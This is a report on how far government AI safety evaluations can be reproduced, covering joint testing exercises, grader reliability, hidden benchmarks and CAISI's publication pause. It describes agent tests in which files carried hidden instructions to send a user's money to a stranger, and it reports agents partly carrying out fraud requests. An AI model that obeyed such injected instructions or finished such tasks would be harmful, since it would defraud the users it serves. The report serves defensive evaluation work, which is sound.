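The formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) fails even more clearly when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 20 items in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester could be certain that the model would never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 20 successes out of 20, both put the lower limit at about 84%. An institute that wants to rule out a failure rate of 5% therefore needs many more than 20 items.

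Mixed models also work poorly when scores are near 0% or 100%. A score of 100% corresponds to infinite log-odds, so the data put no upper limit on the model effect. Bayesian versions avoid infinite estimates by starting from a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, but the result depends partly on that assumption. Luettgau and colleagues' method still gives an answer with fewer than 20 results per group, but testers should check how much that answer changes under a different prior.

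The assumption that a single ability explains the results can also be wrong. If one AI model is better at Linux break-ins and another at Windows ones, no single ranking of tasks by difficulty fits both. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that some AI benchmarks violate the related assumption that items are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Trials may not be independent either. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that its three runs at temperature zero differ only because of small irregularities in the servers and hardware. A standard error calculated from such runs mostly measures variation in the equipment rather than in the model.

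Generalised accuracy has a further weakness that better statistics cannot fix. The formulas assume that the items are a random sample from a larger population, but Miller calls that population hypothetical, and nobody has a list of all possible break-ins to draw from. If the testers wrote only cases of password guessing, the error of 3.0 points applies to similar cases and does not cover cases involving stolen laptops.

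All these standard errors also leave out the laboratory effect, including any effect of the scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used a mixed model with additional terms to estimate how much scaffolds matter. They analysed 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks and measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would stay the same under new conditions. Rankings of complete systems, each an AI model with a particular scaffold, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the AI models themselves had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models did well with one scaffold and badly with another.

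Adding tasks, even infinitely many, would raise the reliability of the model rankings by only about 0.10 at most, because every new task would still run on the same few scaffolds. The exact figures are uncertain, since most of the nine benchmarks that supplied nearly all the runs had only two scaffolds and the others had three. Still, an institute that wants to rank models and has money for more runs should probably spend some of it on a second or third scaffold before adding tasks.

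## What happened when several institutes ran the same tests

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the Network published three joint exercises in which government institutes tested the same AI models and compared their methods. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together, but the exercises are also the most direct evidence of how much government laboratories differ. The first exercise was the smallest and produced the clearest figures.

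### Three laboratories and a mathematics test

The US, UK and Singaporean institutes led the pilot. In October and November 2024, each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with publicly available weights. The benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, which contains questions about short texts, including some that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the institutes accepted that their benchmarks were probably saturated because they wanted to study the process of joint testing rather than produce new scores.

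On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason before answering, and the US and Singapore used the same eight examples. The three institutes' scores still differed by up to 6.5 points. The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

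| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |
| Standard deviation of the three | 3.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Chance explains little of the original spread on GSM8K, since the UK and the US reported error margins of only about half a point. Multiplying a standard deviation of 3.4 points by the factor of 2.8 from ISO 5725 shows that a gap of up to 9.5 points between two institutes would be unsurprising. Three laboratories are too few for a reliable estimate, but the spread was clearly large for such an easy test. Singapore's first result implied that the model got 10% of the problems wrong, almost three times the US figure.

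The close agreement after debugging is weaker evidence because the institutes knew which score they were trying to explain, and they might not have looked so hard for errors if all three had started at 96%. The first results are a better guide to how far off a score might be when an institute tests a model alone. After debugging, a gap of 1.6 points remained between the UK and the US. If their margins are standard errors, the gap is about twice its own standard error, so it may be real. The UK's different worked examples are one possible cause.

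On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and Singapore gave it basic instructions and four examples. The US gave no examples but let the model reason step by step, wrote detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The US result was 9.4 points higher than the UK's on the F1 measure, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gave. This gap shows how much elicitation can affect scores, but because the US changed several things at once, it doesn't show whether the reasoning or the instructions helped more. It also doesn't measure reproducibility in ISO's sense, because the institutes used different methods.

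The US institute also tested the model on MMMLU, a set of questions in 14 languages, and found that it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were in English for every language, which may have widened the gap. No other institute repeated this test.

### Ten languages, tested mostly in Singapore

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented a summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), in Paris in February 2025, and a full report followed in June.

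The institutes wanted to know whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. They took questions from three existing benchmarks, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards, and translated them to produce 6,000 new prompts. The ten languages included English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore gave the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and a model grader judged whether the responses were safe. Speakers of each language at the participating institutes then checked the grader's judgments.

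The automated scores looked fairly similar across languages, apart from outliers in categories such as privacy. But human reviewers found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Part of the apparent similarity may therefore have come from the automated grader missing problems in the languages it handled worst. The human judgements also had weaknesses, because only a few people checked the responses in some languages, and reviewers interpreted the grading criteria differently even within one language.

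Singapore alone ran the model for most languages, so the exercise couldn't show whether those results depended on which laboratory ran it. Australia repeated the Mandarin Chinese tests and Japan the Japanese ones to find out whether the hardware and software a model runs on affect the results, which is much closer to a test of reproducibility. The February summary describes these reruns but doesn't give their scores, so it doesn't show how large any effect was. The institutes used a single run per language for the main results because preliminary runs in English, Japanese and Chinese had given consistent totals.

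A second part of the exercise tested Mistral Large's hacking skills. The UK ran Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean, repeating each task ten times in each language for a total of 800 trials. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. Other members then examined the logs with Inspect's viewer. Everyone had agreed on the prompts beforehand, and the review went faster than in the pilot.

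### Agents that handle private data or commit fraud

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The other participants were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, give the full results but identify the models only by letters, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the same models.

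In Singapore's strand, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller, with public files. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, a careless agent could do harm by accident, for example by posting a message containing a password. All the tools were simulated, so the agents could not send real money or leak real data.

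Singapore ran the agents with Moonshot, and people from the participating institutes judged the results. Averaged across the languages, Model A passed 46% of the tasks and Model B passed 23%. The highest pass rate was about 57%, for Model A in English. The often quoted figure of about 40% for English is the average of both models.

| Language | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% | 41% |
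| French | 51% | 35% | 43% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% | 37% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% | 34% |

The results overview calls safeguards in English "marginally stronger", but the French team's figures show slightly stronger safeguards in French. With one trial of each of 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so either difference could easily be due to chance. Even Model A's 10-point gap between English and Farsi is less than twice its standard error if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Comparing the results task by task would be more precise, since the Farsi tasks are translations of the English ones.

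The pass rate also mixes safety with competence. An agent could pass a task with hidden instructions because it recognised the danger or because it could not follow the instructions. The Canadian team found that Model B did better in Farsi than in English on tasks with harmless users, including those with hidden instructions. They suspected that the agents were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, because their tools failed more often. When the agents started something harmful, they often finished it in English but only partly in Farsi. The team therefore expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

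Harmless tasks had the opposite problem, because an agent could fail them through incompetence without doing any damage. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of these tasks. The institutes recommend separate pass rates for each kind of task, which would make such problems easier to see.

France and South Korea ran variations of the test instead of repeating it. France used a different model and rewrote the grader's instructions, because the original prompt required the grader to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. South Korea ran Model A five times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that temperature had no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models usually passed more often, with one exception in the fraud tasks that it could not explain. These results help testers choose settings, but they don't show whether France or South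 Korea would have obtained Singapore's scores.

### How the graders compared with people

Two models also graded each attempt in the third exercise. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the first disagreed with the human judgement in about 23% of cases on average, and the second in about 28%. The first grader's disagreement rate ranged from 15% to 36% across languages, and the second's from 23% to 41%. Both rates were highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The second grader's developer claimed support only for English, so some of the difference was predictable.

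The graders were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and both graders classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent started carrying out a harmful request, then paused to ask for details. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some graders passed it because the harm was incomplete. One grader identified that an agent had started a harmful task but still labelled the response an outright refusal.

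Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a disagreement of 23% can change the pass rate by less than 23 points. In Farsi, for example, one grader was mostly too lenient on fraud but slightly more often too strict than too lenient on leaks. An institute that looked only at the overall pass rate could miss both errors.

The human judgements were also imperfect. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. The organisers kept the graders' results out of the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing annotators, but the results were still available for reference. Some annotators may have looked at them, which would make the true disagreement larger than measured.

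### Changing the settings of a hacking test

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two openly available models, E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the office's role. All three institutes first ran both benchmarks at a temperature of 0.7, with ten trials per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each then varied one setting and kept the others constant, except that the comparison of prompts used a temperature of 1.0 throughout.

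| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's score on InterCode fell by about 39%; Model F was much less sensitive |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Number of trials per task | Uncertainty fell up to about five trials, then levelled off |
| Prompts that asked for more reasoning | Model E fell from 67.5% to about 62% on InterCode, and Model F from 56.5% to between 51% and 56% |
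| One of the main tools removed | Slightly lower scores, but many more tokens used |

The joint analysis with the HiBayES software found no significant effect from the prompts or tools, whereas small differences in method moved scores by several points in the pilot. These results may be compatible, because the pilot's largest error came from a program that misread or cut off correct answers, and a hacking task usually ends with a secret string that software can easily check. The third exercise also had wide confidence intervals, so a new prompt could have lowered scores by 5 points without the drop being statistically significant.

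Removing a tool had only a small effect on scores, partly because the models found other ways to do the same work. Without the Python tool, they ran Python from the command line, where it was still installed. On InterCode, this increased Model E's token use 13-fold and Model F's 120-fold. A laboratory that forgot to provide the tool might therefore get a similar score using far more tokens, or a much lower score under a tighter token limit.

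Testers cannot tell from the number of failures at the token limit whether a model needs more tokens. Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens in 81% of its failed Cybench trials, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model kept repeating ideas that had already failed. Model F reached the limit in only 19% of its failed trials and often gave up long before. Both models stopped benefiting from extra tokens before 1 million. A more capable model might make good use of a higher limit, so testers should check this one before copying it.

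The published accounts disagree about which model was sensitive to temperature. In the detailed analysis, Model E got worse as the temperature rose and Model F hardly changed, but the report's key findings and UK AISI's summary reverse the two models. The detailed version is more likely to be right, because it includes scores at each temperature and attributes Model F's stability to additional settings that prevented it from choosing very unlikely words.

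The institutes also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one InterCode task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Another task required downloading a file that the virtual machine could not reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such environment problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Some of these tasks could still be solved in other ways, so these problems did not cause every such failure. A second laboratory that used the same files would probably reproduce the low scores.

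### How far model graders disagree with each other

The third exercise compared graders mainly with people. Researchers from Canada and Singapore, two members of the Network, later compared graders with each other in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). They had six models judge the same responses from GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model. The responses were to 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. Each grader answered six yes-or-no questions about each response.

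The researchers measured agreement in two ways. Overlap is the percentage of cases in which two graders give the same answer. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement and uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa, but works for more than two graders. The table gives their results for English.

| Question | Advice: overlap | Advice: alpha | Violence and crime: overlap | Violence and crime: alpha |
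|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain the decision? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Does it respect cultural context? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

A low alpha does not always indicate a serious problem. GPT-4o Mini almost never refused to give advice, and with so few refusals to compare, the graders could agree 99.8% of the time and still have a modest alpha. Their disagreement about whether the advice was safe is more worrying. One grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, rejected most of the responses because it judged such advice unsafe for an AI system to give at all, while the others accepted most of them. If five graders accepted everything and the sixth rejected 79% of responses,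 the average agreement between graders would be about 74%, which is what the researchers found. An institute that used Claude Haiku 4.5 as its grader could therefore report that GPT-4o Mini was mostly unsafe, while one that used another grader could report that it was mostly safe.

This disagreement is largely about the meaning of "safe", so more trials would not resolve it. A more specific question, such as whether the response tells the user to consult a qualified adviser, might help. But the graders also missed things explicitly mentioned in the rubric. One marked the Hindi version of a response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original safe although it lacked them too. The study measures agreement and cannot show which grader was right, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human judgements for comparison. All the responses also came from one model.

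Other studies found much better agreement. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity in different countries, three graders had kappas between 0.60 and 0.84. In *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how agents respond to a computer break-in, pairs of graders gave the same score at 72% to 75% of checkpoints. Their scores closely matched a security expert's on a sample of 60 checkpoints, with a weighted kappa of 0.94. Checking whether an agent completed a step leaves less room for interpretation than judging whether financial advice is safe.

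Graders can disagree even when the question is precise. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), four graders had to find the step where an agent went wrong, and all four named the same step in only 3 of 57 runs. Two graders from the same model family agreed with each other far more often than with the other two, so adding related graders to a panel may increase agreement without improving accuracy.

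A grader can also be consistent and still disagree with the test's own scoring. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a grader that gave the same answer on 98.2% of repeated judgements but matched the scoring of the tau2-bench agent test only 56.2% of the time. The test's scoring could contain errors, but random variation in the grader can't explain such a large difference. Institutes that use different graders should therefore exchange logs and score each other's outputs before they conclude that the tested model behaved differently.

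### What a proper interlaboratory study would add

In a proper interlaboratory study, every laboratory tests the same frozen model with the same protocol and submits its results before it sees anyone else's. The three exercises only partly meet these conditions.

| Result | Same model and protocol in several laboratories? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K before debugging | Nearly | A rough size for the laboratory effect |
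| GSM8K after debugging | Nearly, but not independently | That shared code and logs can explain a difference |
| SQuAD2.0 | No, the prompts differed | The effect of elicitation |
| Australian and Japanese reruns | Yes, for one language each | The effect of hardware and serving software, given the scores |
| Pass rates of agents by language | No, Singapore ran them all | Possible differences between languages |
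| Cybersecurity baseline | Yes, in three laboratories | The laboratory effect, given separate scores |
| Gaps between graders and people | No | Possible errors in automated scoring |

The cybersecurity baseline came closest to a proper study. Three institutes ran it with common settings, but the chapter on cybersecurity results does not give each institute's scores. Publishing those scores, with the number of successes on each task, would provide a first estimate of the laboratory effect for agents without new runs. Even a rough estimate would help readers judge later government results.

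The Network can reasonably reply that such a study would have been premature. ISO 5725 is designed for laboratories that already have a standard method, and in 2025 the institutes were still working out how to translate a tool or define a pass. Measuring precisely how far their results differed on a faulty test would have been of little use. This argument is weaker for simple question-and-answer tests, where the methods are more mature and the pilot had already found a large discrepancy.

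The division of labour also makes the laboratory effect harder to estimate. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the published records of all three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office also ran tests or variations in at least one of the later exercises, but Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya designed fraud tasks for the third exercise, which Singapore ran and scored with its own instruments. The records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose this role or lacked the means to do more. Either way, an institute that only translates and annotates cannot contribute to the estimate, so a proper study would have to give all participants direct access to the model and enough computing power.

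Such a study need not be very expensive. Ten institutes could each download the same model files and run 200 questions five times, for a total of 10,000 trials. In the second exercise, the UK ran 13 times as many on a single benchmark. In the study's first round, all the institutes would use the same code, so differences would come mainly from hardware, serving software and mistakes in the set-up. In the second round, each institute would rebuild the test from the written protocol. But the results would apply most directly to models with downloadable files. For a closed model, the developer would have to keep one version unchanged for all the institutes.

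Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one from July 2025. The Network has since concentrated on guidance. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss best practices and open questions in automated testing (NIST, 2026), and the guide to automated tests followed in July 2026.

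## Hidden test data and unpublished results

Contamination occurs when a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training, so that its score partly measures memory. Suppose a model's training data included a web page with the answers to 50 of the 200 break-in items. If the model could solve 60% of such items without having seen the answers, it would get all 50 memorised items right and about 90 of the other 150, for a score of about 70%. A second laboratory that reran the test would also get about 70%, because the model would still have memorised those answers.

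Sequestration keeps test data away from developers so that models can't be trained on it. The testers store the questions and answers on their own computers and publish only the scores. Public test questions can end up in training data even if every developer is honest, because developers train models on vast amounts of internet text, where people copy and discuss the questions.

A hidden test can also expose contamination of a public one. If the same experts write 400 questions and publish a random half, a model should do about equally well on both halves. Scores of 80% on the public half and 65% on the hidden half would differ by more than three standard errors, and contamination would be the most likely explanation.

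How well the questions stay hidden depends on where the model runs. If the testers run the model from its files on their own computers, the questions never leave those computers. If they send the questions to the developer's servers, the developer receives all of them, though not the answers. This does not affect the first score, but a developer could keep the questions, pay experts to answer them, and train its next model on the questions and answers. A contract can forbid this, but the testers might never notice a breach.

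Developers can also exploit a hidden test by entering many times. Luck inflates the best score from ten entries, as it did the best score from ten prompts in the earlier example. The inflation is about 3 points if each entry has a 50% chance of answering each of 600 questions correctly. Testers can limit the number of entries or publish all the scores.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In NIST's Text Retrieval Conference, which started in 1992, participants receive documents and search queries, run their own search systems, and send the results back for scoring. NIST has tested video analysis in a similar way. In a surveillance test described by NIST (2014), entrants obtained the videos under a licence and returned their systems' outputs. According to NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024), entrants in another video test still used their own hardware, and the test set was the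 same as in four earlier challenges, so entrants could study the videos for years. NIST's face recognition tests protect the test data better, because developers submit their software and NIST runs it on photographs the developers never see.

The Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST launched in July 2026, tests general AI models on hidden data. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, and participation is voluntary. The programme's road map describes two kinds of participant (NIST, 2026). Data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can get, and receive measurements of how well leading models perform the task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data.

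According to NIST's *FAQs*, any model that works with NIST's programming interface can enter. NIST protects the data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive material that is not secret. Neither document specifies whose computers would run a closed model, meaning one whose developer does not want to release its files. NIST should settle this publicly, because a test that sends its images to a developer's servers would be much less secure than the face recognition tests.

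The programme started with three tests involving images and the results of one model. The model, which NIST calls only "Example Model 1", is open source and dates from autumn 2025. NIST dates all three datasets to April 2026, so the model cannot have trained on these images. The table takes the number of trials from NIST's *AITE Overview* and the scores from its *AITE Test Results*. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

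| Test | What the model must do | Trials | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Estimate the probabilities that an image shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome variants | Decide whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of DNA sequencing data | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.561 (0.549–0.572) |
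| Public safety events | Decide from three video frames whether an event is taking place | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 (0.031–0.104) |

Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons, and researchers hope to use them in quantum computers. Tuning them takes experts a long time, and the test covers one small step of that work. NIST (2026) defines the score as the squared difference between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones, averaged over the three probabilities and all the images. Example Model 1 did worse than an entrant that ignored the images and always answered one third for each probability, which would score at most 2/9, or 0.22.

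It also did worse than guessing on the genome test. The score averages how often the model accepts a list that contains an error and how often it rejects a correct list (NIST, 2026). Always giving the same answer would score 0.5. The model scored 0.561, which bad luck cannot explain over 10,000 trials. Some feature of the images may mislead the model, the model may have misinterpreted the prompt, or the scoring may contain a mistake. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't have the images or the logs.

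The public safety score is even harder to interpret. The formula from NIST (2026) is

score = *P*_miss + *β* × *P*_false alarm

where *P*_miss is the share of real events that the model misses and *P*_false alarm is the share of harmless scenes that it reports as events. The weight *β* depends on the cost of each error and on how rare events are. NIST assumes that 1% of scenes show an event and sets the cost of a miss at 1 and that of a false alarm at 20, so *β* is 20 × 0.99/0.01, or 1,980. A single false alarm in 3,000 trials would then add at least 0.66 to the score. A score of 0.069 would mean that the model raised no false alarms at all and missed only 7% of events, which would be surprising after its results on the other tests.

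NIST may have swapped the two costs by mistake, since missing an emergency is usually worse than making a dispatcher look at three pictures. In that case *β* would be 4.95, and the same score could include some false alarms. Or NIST may have posted the cost before the final step of the calculation. Publishing the two error rates separately would resolve the question without revealing the images.

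NIST plans to publish a leaderboard with each model's name, scores and uncertainty, and a general report at least once a year. It posts the results of all submitted systems and names the organisations that submitted them, so a developer cannot hide a bad score after entering. A developer can still test its model privately and decide not to enter.

AITE is far from its goal of hundreds of fully automated tests. The evaluation period began in August 2026, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, and in the current phase NIST accepts only a very limited number of additional tests and models. NIST also warns against expecting performance on these tasks to carry over to new ones.

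### DualChem

DualChem, which Scale AI published in October 2026, is a hidden test on a more dangerous subject, chemistry. It is the first product of a research partnership between Scale and CAISSI that began in February 2025. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, explained that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to begin with.

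DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected them, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic and their answers could serve good or bad purposes, whereas existing tests focused on openly harmful requests. An example would be how to synthesise a protein, since much the same process can produce a useful or harmful substance. Scale keeps the questions secret because, according to Fenkell, models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely.

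Scale tested about 30 advanced models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, so chance does not explain the gap between typical and top models. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dual-use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

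The finding about refusals is probably more useful than the accuracy figures. Scale wanted to know how much a language model could help a novice, but accuracy does not measure that directly. A novice might be unable to use a correct answer in a laboratory, or might be able to find it in a textbook anyway. To interpret the 67%, a reader would also need to know how human chemists do on the same questions and whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

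All these figures come from Scale, which has a commercial interest in more such work. Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could "build this over and over again" for the government in other subjects. The results may still be right, but this interest is a good reason for someone outside the company to check them.

### How others could check a hidden test

Secrecy keeps a test valid but prevents most kinds of checking. An outside laboratory without the items and logs can carry out only the last of the four levels of repetition, retesting with its own questions. Testers can reduce this problem in several ways, but each has drawbacks.

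**A second institute runs the hidden test.** This is the only method that measures reproducibility in ISO's sense while the items are still secret. CAISSI could give DualChem to UK AISI, for example, since the two institutes have an agreement to share research and model testing. The second institute would need a copy of the items on its own computers, because staff who visited the first laboratory and used its equipment would not detect errors in that equipment. But every copy makes a leak more likely, the two institutes would share any wrong answers in the key, and the public would have to trust both.

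**The testers publish sample items.** Scale does this for another of its tests, *SciPredict*, which asks models to predict the results of scientific experiments. Outsiders can check the samples for ambiguous questions and wrong answers, provided the testers choose them at random. If 10% of a test's items were faulty, a random sample of ten would contain no faulty items about 35% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 4% of the time. The testers can't reuse the published items, and developers learn the format of the rest.

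**The testers publish the protocol and code without the data.** This is worthwhile because anyone can use NIST's test specifications to calculate what a guessing model would score or to question the penalty for a false alarm. However, the specifications are incomplete. The quantum and public safety specifications mention a "fixed prompt" without giving its wording, which a second laboratory would need to rebuild the test. Readers also cannot check the answer key. Four experts inspected all the labelled quantum dot diagrams, but for the genome test an expert checked only samples of the new data, although earlier work had validated the method.

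**Approved reviewers read the logs.** This costs less than a new run and can reveal errors that don't show in the scores. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a paper on testing agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking would pass the agent even if it made a serious mistake on the way. Reviewers can find such mistakes, but they cannot tell how the model would behave in another run. An outside organisation should select the reviewers, because a testing body that chose its own could avoid critical ones.

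**The testers retire items and release them later.** If DualChem replaced 100 questions a year, outsiders could eventually check the old ones and all the scores based on them. The check might come too late to affect a decision about a particular model, and experts would have to write 100 new questions every year. New questions may be easier or harder than old ones, so the testers would need to run some models on both sets before comparing scores from different years. Some chemistry questions would be dangerous to release, so reviewers with permission to see them would have to do the checking instead.

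Testing on very recent material can reduce the need for secrecy. SciPredict takes its questions from papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025, so a model trained only on older text cannot have memorised the results. Anyone could repeat such a test, but the protection disappears as developers train on newer text, and agents with internet access may find the papers.

### The US centre stops publishing

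The methods above depend on testers publishing at least a score, which outsiders can compare with their own results. In June 2026, the US government stopped publishing scores from CAISI's assessments of advanced models.

CAISI was still publishing and expanding its work in the spring. It released an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, and a few days later the Commerce Department announced the centre's three newest testing agreements with developers, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, the department removed the section about these agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

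On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre in November, so it is unclear whether the order was the only reason for the pause.

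If the pause was meant to last only until the tests required by the order were ready, it should have ended in August. A White House official said the government had completed the voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But in November, the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The official had mentioned talks on next steps, so the administration could argue it was still implementing the order.

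The government has not released the framework either, CBS News reported in September. The order calls for a classified process, so at least part of the framework was bound to be secret. Without the framework, outsiders don't know how many trials the government runs, how it elicits a model's abilities or what score would make a model a "covered frontier model". They also cannot judge whether two developers receive equal treatment.

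The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also doubts that all the agencies responsible for the process can carry it out. One of them, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials. If the framework were public, experts could at least judge whether it was realistic for an agency in that condition.

The halt does not cover everything at NIST. AITE, which a different division runs, posts its scores. Two sources told Transformer that CAISI has continued to test advanced models. NIST also lists a preliminary assessment by UK AISI and CAISI of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. This is a rare published case of two government institutes assessing the same advanced model together, and if it came out after 9 June, the halt had at least one exception. The results of DualChem, which was joint work,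 reached the public through Scale, a company, while CAISI itself now publishes little or nothing.

### Money and independence

In 2026, a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, raised CAISI's funding to about $15 million. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at a little more than one-sixth of UK AISI's with the loan and about one-eighth without it. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that UK AISI contributed more, but CAISI may have given developers findings that the developers did not publish.

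In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

The informal reporting to the White House that former officials described has raised further concern about the centre's independence. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that a closer connection could bring the centre more attention and money. No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a result. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders could not tell if someone had, and honest results would be equally hard to defend.

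### Should the government withhold its results?

The national-security case for withholding results is strongest for tests of hacking ability. A report that explains how a model broke into a system could help criminals do the same, and even a ranking could help them choose a model. Results can also reveal what intelligence agencies know and which weaknesses they can detect. Finally, developers may show the government more if they know it will keep the findings confidential.

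Senator Ted Budd (2026), who asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish again, accepts part of this case. He praises the NSA's expertise and warns that foreign states might steal American technology or manipulate models. But he argues that published tests help other researchers build better tests, and that businesses need to know about dangerous products. He cites CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, which described serious security flaws in models that anyone can download. Withholding those reports would have left users without a warning, even though attackers could still get the models. Budd asks for publication only "to the extent possible", so he would presumably accept exceptions for sensitive details.

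Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. He wants the government to explain its decisions in public. In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which CAISI appears to have tested only days earlier. Transformer reports that the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Without the results, nobody outside the government can judge whether the block was justified.

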